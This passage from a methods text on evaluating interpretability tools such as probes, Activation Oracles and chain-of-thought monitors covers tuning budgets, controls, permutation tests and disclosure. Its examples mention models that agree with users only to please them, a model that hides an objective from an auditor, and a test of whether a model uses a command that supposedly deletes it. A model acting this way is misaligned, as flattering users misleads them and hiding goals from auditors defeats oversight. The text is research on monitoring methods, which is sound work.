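A lens, verbalizer or direct question stops being label-free when someone uses labelled examples to choose its settings, although this is weaker supervision than training. Choosing one of 64 configurations can take at most six bits of information from the labels, while fitting a probe adjusts thousands of weights.

Even one bit of information from labels, such as which direction a probe should use, can determine whether the probe scores well or badly. The self-description probe above needs labels as well as a question and its two possible answers. Von Klinski and colleagues chose its layer with labels, and they note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed its direction because of their results. At layer 36, the probe scored 0.196 on the first test. Reversing it again would raise that score to 0.804 but lower the last score in the table from 0.956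 to 0.044, so only labels could show which direction to use.

Liu and colleagues show how labels affect another method that needs no training. The method counts an answer as correct if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. On news summaries, they used worked examples from the same outside dataset throughout and changed only the data for choosing the threshold.

| Source of the threshold | Accuracy on XSum | Accuracy on CNN Daily Mail |
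|---|---|---|
| A different kind of task | 52.1% | 61.9% |
| The other summary dataset | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| The same dataset | 54.5% | 62.5% |

Labels from the same dataset were best in both cases, but they beat labels from a different kind of task by at most 2.4 points. For CNN Daily Mail, a threshold from the more similar dataset was the worst of the three, so an auditor can't assume that the closest available labels are the safest.

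Choosing between two questions takes few labels. If their true accuracies are 60 and 70 per cent and their errors are independent, 20 labelled examples would identify the better one about three times in four, and 100 would do so about 93 per cent of the time. In many applications, someone can label that many by hand. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may have no labelled examples. She could train other models to hide known objectives and choose her settings on those, but this is again choosing on other tasks, and the settings may not transfer.

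### Reporting a default and a tuned score

Since users differ in the labels they have, a comparison should report two scores for every method. The first uses default settings that required no labels from the task. The second uses settings chosen on the shared validation set. The comparison should also report how many labels were used and how many configurations were tried to choose those settings.

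| Method | Default without labels from the task | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trained on public data from another task, at a layer fixed by earlier work | Trained on the task, with layer, tokens and penalty chosen on validation data |
| Lens | Published layer range and word list | Layers and word list chosen on validation data |
| Activation Oracle | Recommended layer and tokens, one plain question | Layer, tokens and question chosen on validation data |
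| Black-box questioning | One plain question with the full text | Question and amount of text chosen on validation data |

An auditor without labels would have to use a probe from another task, so the probe's default is relevant to that auditor even if it looks unfair. The tuned scores are more relevant to a developer with plenty of labelled data. If the two columns rank the methods differently, each ranking can be correct for a different user.

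A default counts as label-free only if nobody set it using the test benchmark or data from the same task. If a developer tries ten questions on a benchmark, publishes the best as the recommended wording and then reports its score on that benchmark as the "default", that score is tuned. The safest defaults come from work that predates the benchmark, even if better ones now exist.

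## Equal search budgets and controls given the same choices

Choosing settings on validation data keeps the selection from inflating test scores, but a method with a larger search still has more chances to find a good configuration. Researchers therefore also have to decide how much searching to allow each method. They can measure this search budget in configurations tried, compute, labels or their own time, and the choice of measure can change which method scores best.

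### One comparison, four budgets

Suppose a researcher compares a linear probe with an Activation Oracle on Qwen3-8B. She can fit the probe at 36 layers, five read positions and six penalty strengths, which makes 1,080 configurations. If each fit takes two seconds, the whole sweep takes 36 minutes. An oracle for this model takes about 10 GPU hours to train, so she trains only three, with different learning rates.

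| What she holds equal | What the probe gets | What the oracle gets | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations (3 each) | 3 of its 1,080 | All 3 training runs | Oracle |
| Compute (30 GPU hours) | The full sweep, 50 times over | 3 training runs | Probe |
| Labels (20) | Too few to fit 4,096 weights well | Enough for a rough choice between two questions | Oracle |
| Researcher time (one day) | An automatic sweep, if labelled data exist | Time to write questions and read answers | Probe with labelled data, oracle without |

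Giving the oracle and the probe the same number of configurations makes little sense here. Training the oracle 1,080 times would take 15 months on one chip, and limiting the probe to three configurations would miss most of the layers.

A comparison at equal compute favours the probe on a single task, but the probe needs a new sweep for every task, whereas an oracle can be trained once and used for many. Sweeps for about 17 tasks would take as long as training one oracle. If a paper counts all of the oracle's training against a single task, it overstates the compute per task for someone who uses the oracle every day.

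The type of budget doesn't always matter. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. It first gave each optimizer the same number of trials, then simulated 1,000 searches with equal computing time, and reached the same conclusions. But a training step takes about as long with any of those optimizers, whereas in the example above, training an oracle takes 18,000 times as long as fitting a probe.

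Researcher time is the hardest budget to measure because few people record it. *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* describes how researchers tested more than five variants of methods based on sparse autoencoders and worked hard on formatting the output of a circuit tracer, a tool for following how a model computes its answer. Neither beat black-box questioning, although methods based on gradients did. The negative result is more convincing because so much of the researchers' effort went into the methods that lost.

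### Searching without retraining

The oracle has more than three configurations because, although training fixes its weights, the researcher can change the reading layer, tokens and question with every query. Three reading depths, 12 token windows and five questions give 180 configurations of one trained oracle. Scoring them all on 200 validation items takes 36,000 short queries, or half an hour at an assumed 20 queries a second. That is about as long as the probe's sweep and a twentieth of the time needed for one training run.

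In Bauer and colleagues' backtracking test, widening the token window alone moved an oracle from below a black-box baseline to above it. Tuning a probe's read position while leaving a trained oracle at its default is therefore hard to justify.

A sensible compromise is to search thoroughly, for both methods, over every setting that needs no retraining, and to take the training settings from earlier work. The oracle's training would still be less well tuned than the probe's, so a narrow win for the probe would be weak evidence that it is the better method.

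Picking the best of 1,080 configurations also need not inflate the probe's score much more than picking the best of a few questions inflates the oracle's. In the earlier example, with 200 test items and error correlations of 0.95 between probes and 0.5 between questions, the best of 1,080 equally good probes would score about 2.4 points too high, compared with about 1.9 points for the best of three oracle questions.

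### Scores at every budget

A researcher can show how the comparison changes as the search budget grows, instead of picking one budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of randomly chosen trials, $n$. Researchers can estimate this curve from trials they have already run.

One test compared logistic regression with a convolutional neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did better with more. Another test compared three ways of representing words, with the budget measured in time. Fixed word vectors (GloVe) were best below two hours, context-dependent vectors (ELMo) between about six hours and a day, and ELMo vectors with further training at around ten days.

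However, a validation curve includes selection optimism, so it rises with $n$ even if all configurations are equally good. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, had already given a version that avoids this by choosing on validation data and averaging test scores. Rank $B$ completed trials from the lowest validation score to the highest, and let $t_{(j)}$ be the test score of the trial in place $j$. The estimated test score for a budget of $n$ trials is

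$$\hat T_n = \sum_{j=1}^{B} w_j\, t_{(j)}, \qquad w_j = \left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that trial $j$ has the best validation score among $n$ random draws from the $B$ trials.

This formula allows the same trial to come up twice, so it tends to underestimate what $n$ different trials would achieve. According to *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Tang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the estimator of Dodge and colleagues is biased and introduced an unbiased one. Drawing without repeats removes the bias, and the weights become

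$$w_j = \binom{j-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{B}{n}$$

Suppose five random probe configurations have test accuracies of 50, 55, 62, 72 and 82 per cent, in order of validation score. Five oracle configurations have test accuracies of 70, 72, 71, 74 and 73 per cent. With two trials, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the probe's expected test accuracy is 5.5 + 12.4 + 21.6 + 32.8 = 72.3 per cent.

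| Trials allowed | Probe | Oracle | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2 | 72.0 | Oracle |
| 2 | 72.3 | 72.8 | Oracle |
| 3 | 77.0 | 73.1 | Probe |
| 4 | 80.0 | 73.2 | Probe |
| 5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | Probe |

The oracle is better for someone who can try only one or two configurations, and the probe is better for anyone who can try more. The oracle's score falls slightly at the end because the configuration with the best validation score is only second best on the test data.

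Bajgar and colleagues also give a shortcut for scores that are roughly normally distributed:

$$T_n = \mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\, m_n$$

Here $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test scores across configurations, and $m_n$ is the average largest value of $n$ standard normal draws (1.54 for 10). If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and $\rho$ is 0.5, the best of 10 trials on validation data scores on average 6.2 points above the mean there but only 3.1 points above the mean on test data, and the difference between these gains is selection optimism. In some experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, the correlation was almost zero, so choosing the configuration with the best validation score hardly improved the test score.

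These curves assume that researchers pick configurations at random, so they don't describe a search in which someone rewrites a question after reading the wrong answers. They can also understate how well a method with a wide range of settings performs. The probe's 64.2 per cent for one trial is an average over good and bad configurations, but a sensible user with only one trial would start at a middle layer. The plot should therefore show the published default as a separate point.

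### Giving controls the same choices

Equal budgets don't show how much of a score someone could get by searching over settings with an uninformative method. A selection-matched control does. The researcher

1. removes the part of the method she wants to test, such as the oracle's training;
2. gives the control the same list of configurations, the same validation data and the same rule for choosing;
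3. repeats the control if it has a random part, to see how much its score varies;
4. reports the method's score, the control's score and the difference.

Each control answers a different question.

| Method | Control | What a lead over the control measures |
|---|---|---|
| Activation verbalizer | The same model without verbalizer training | What the training added |
| Probe with a fixed direction | Random or unrelated directions | Whether this direction is special |
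| Probe fitted to labels | The same probe fitted to shuffled labels | Whether the activations predict the labels |
| Lens with a word list | Lists of irrelevant words | Whether these words matter |

The second step can change the conclusion. When Donnelly and colleagues chose the best readout separately for an oracle with its training switched off, most of the apparent benefit of training disappeared. If the real method could reverse its scores, the control must be able to as well, since reversing turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7.

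A control can be too weak even when it has the same choices as the method being tested. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction drawn at random may miss most of that variation. Directions for unrelated properties, such as a text's topic, are a stronger control because they pick up real differences between prompts.

In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how to tell from a neural network's weights which kinds of images it was trained on. Their probes read weights rather than activations, but they also require choosing a layer. The new method subtracts a reference from a layer's weights before reading them. In one version, the reference is the network's weights before fine-tuning. They used controls to find out why the method worked, including one that subtracted a random matrix of the same overall size.

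| Network | Nothing subtracted | Random matrix | Weights before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.09% | 91.19% | 96.82% |
| SupViT | 92.41% | 92.28% | 95.93% |
| MAE | 81.24% | 82.46% | 83.84% |
| DINO | 77.88% | 76.82% | 77.89% |

On ResNet, the random-matrix control produced almost none of the gain. On MAE, it produced nearly half of the 2.60-point gain, so the new method led the control by 1.38 points. On DINO, the new method led the control by about a point but was level with the older method that subtracts nothing. A paper should therefore report the lead over the best existing method as well as the lead over the control.

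Shin and colleagues also checked whether an older method improved when it was given more complex features of the weights. On ResNet, accuracy rose from 91.09 to 93.66 per cent, but a control of the same size without those features reached 92.36 per cent. On MAE and DINO, the control did better than the version with the features.

### Shuffled labels when someone chose the layer

A permutation test repeats an analysis many times with shuffled labels to find out what scores chance can produce. If the researcher reports the best layer, each repetition must choose its own best layer too:

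```
for b in 1 to B:
    y = shuffle(labels)              # same shuffle for every layer
    for each layer:
        a[layer] = score(layer, y)   # repeat all other tuning here
    null[b] = max(a)

p = (1 + number of null[b] >= best real score) / (B + 1)
```

A significance test is too lenient if the best layer is chosen for the real labels but not for the shuffled ones. Suppose a researcher checks 20 layers and compares the best one only with results from shuffled labels at that layer. If the layers' results were independent, meaningless labels would pass a 5 per cent significance test 64 per cent of the time. Results from real layers are correlated, so the true rate would be lower, but probably still well above 5 per cent.

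Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty again in every shuffle but tested each layer separately, so no test of his peak balanced accuracy of 0.87 accounts for choosing the best of 20 layers. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation, because with his 42 clarifying replies and 58 others, the best of 20 independent uninformative layers would average only about 0.60.

The usual correction for 20 tests, which multiplies each p-value by 20, would be too strict here. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, so even a perfect probe would have a corrected p-value of about 0.10. Taking the maximum within each shuffle avoids this problem, and it needs no extra probes if every layer uses the same shuffled labels.

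If a researcher picks the layer on validation data and reports its test score, they should do the same for each shuffle instead of taking the highest test score. When prompts share a template, the shuffling should also preserve those groups. Otherwise the shuffled data will lack the near-duplicates that make the real data easier to predict.

Jalal-Kamali's steering work needed less correction because he did not choose the layer by its effect on replies. He took the direction from layer 40, in the middle of the range where his probe worked. Removing this direction from the model's activations cut the number of clarifying replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, while removing a random direction left 19. When he swapped the training and test prompts, the number fell from 23 to 5, while removing a random direction left it at 23. Testing only one random direction in each comparison shows little about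 how much such results vary, but no search had inflated the effect of his chosen direction.

### Results without a chosen layer

Another approach is to compare the methods at every layer. Shin and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer for their main results, but they also plotted each method's test accuracy at every layer, averaged over five training runs. The curves for the new method and its two closest rivals have similar shapes, and the new method is generally higher at the most informative layers, so its lead doesn't depend on a single favorable layer.

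Summaries of such curves can disagree. Suppose method A scores 60, 64, 68, 72, 90 and 66 at six layers, and method B scores 62, 66, 70, 74, 76 and 68.

| Summary | A | B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, fixed in advance | 72 | 74 | Whether that layer suits one method better |
| Average over layers 3 to 5 | 76.7 | 73.3 | Large differences within the band |
| Share of layers won | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | The size of each lead |
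| Median over all layers | 67 | 69 | How well the best layer works |
| Minimum | 60 | 62 | Every layer except the worst |
| Best layer, if validation data find it | 90 | 76 | How well the method works elsewhere |

Method B looks better on four of the six rows, but method A is the better choice for anyone with enough labels to find layer 5. The median and minimum are more useful to someone who can't choose a layer reliably. The share of layers won can also look more convincing than it is, because neighbouring layers carry similar information. Winning on 30 of 36 layers is much weaker evidence than winning on 30 of 36 independent datasets.

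Averaging a method's scores over several layers is different from averaging its outputs over those layers, which Donnelly and colleagues did with their lens. Combining outputs creates a new method, which may do better or worse than the original method does at each layer.

Whole-curve summaries suit the methods that Shin and colleagues compared, because researchers can train each one separately at every layer. They are less suitable for comparing a probe with an Activation Oracle, which would score lower at early layers that its training did not include. Few people would use an oracle at those layers, so the lower average would be a poor measure of its practical value.

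### Probes and oracles with the same labels

Labels should be considered separately, because a probe trained on thousands of labeled examples has an obvious advantage over a verbalizer that has seen none. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, provides nine tasks for studying this advantage. The tasks concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They include predicting whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens and determining whether it agreed with a user's opinion only because the user had stated it. Another task is to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, after being told repeatedly that its answers are wrong, will use a command that supposedly deletes it.

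The researchers determined many of the correct answers by running the model repeatedly. For the stopping task, they generated 50 continuations from each test point and kept the point only if at least 45 agreed.

One paper compared three types of probe and a word-frequency classifier with monitors, which were prompts asking GPT-5.2 to judge the reasoning from its text. The methods received very different amounts of tuning and data.

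| Method | Labelled examples | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, attention and autoencoder probes | A full training set, up to 46,160 examples | 50 trials each, then 99 possible thresholds, chosen on validation data |
| Word-frequency classifier | A full training set | Penalty chosen by cross-validation |
| Monitor with examples | A handful | Several versions of the prompt |
| Monitor without examples | None in the prompt | Several versions of the prompt |

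The monitors could give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100, and the scored versions had a threshold tuned on validation data. The probes' settings and thresholds were chosen to maximize the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases rejected. Random guessing scores 0.25 on this measure.

On the stopping task, all three probes had AUCs above 0.90 even when their training data came from subjects other than the mathematics puzzles in the test. The monitors did worse than chance under those conditions. The yes-or-no monitor with examples predicted in every case that the model would stop, although only half the cases were positive. Ivanova and colleagues don't claim that no monitor could do the task, and they acknowledge that labels give the trained methods a natural advantage. A later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, used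 monitors with optimized prompts. No type of method was best on every task there, and the monitors often did no better than chance.

Some of the differences also depend on small validation sets. One version of the self-deletion task has only 32 validation examples. For a method that correctly classifies 70 per cent of each class, the main measure would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the choice of settings and threshold is noisy. On this task, the probes and the scored monitors had similar AUCs, and Ivanova and colleagues attribute the differences in the main measure to poor thresholds.

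Bauer and colleagues trained Activation Oracles on these same narrow tasks, and the oracles matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. This suggests that, on these tasks, an oracle learns no more from the same labels than a much simpler classifier.

The evidence is limited because Bauer and colleagues give no scores for these runs and don't describe how they tuned the oracles or the probes. If the probes had the 50 trials that Ivanova and colleagues used and the oracles had only one or two training runs, a tie could hide an advantage for the oracles. Bauer and colleagues warn that changing the learning rate or the size of the added weights can destabilize an oracle's training, so a default setting could easily be bad.

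A more informative comparison would plot both methods' scores against the number of task labels, starting from zero, where the oracle can answer questions but the probe can't be fitted. The plot would show how many labels the probe needs to match the oracle, and whether training the oracle further on those labels keeps its score as high as the probe's.

### What to disclose for each method

Readers need to know how much searching went into each score to judge a comparison. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported all the details they recommend. They also estimated from their own trials that one earlier result had taken about 18 GPU days of tuning, a figure missing from the original paper.

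The checklist below uses the probe and oracle from the start of this section, with invented entries where the example gave none.

| Disclose | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried, including abandoned ones | 36 layers, 5 positions, 6 penalties | 3 learning rates, then 3 depths, 12 windows and 5 questions |
| How the researcher searched | Every combination | Learning rate first, then every combination of the rest |
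| Settings never varied, and their source | Scaling of activations, library default | Injection layer and strength, from earlier work |
| Labels from the task | 600 for training, 200 for choosing | 200 for choosing |
| Rule for choosing | Highest validation AUC, ties to the earliest layer | Highest validation AUC, ties to the shortest window |
| Compute | 36 minutes | 30 GPU hours for training, 30 minutes for queries |
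| Researcher time | 2 hours | 1 day, mostly writing questions |
| Repeated training runs | None | None |
| Scores | Default, tuned, and validation score of every configuration | Default, tuned, and validation score of every configuration |
| Control with the same choices | Shuffled labels, all 1,080 configurations | Training switched off, all 180 query configurations |
| Changes made after seeing test results | None | One question reworded, then scored on new test data |
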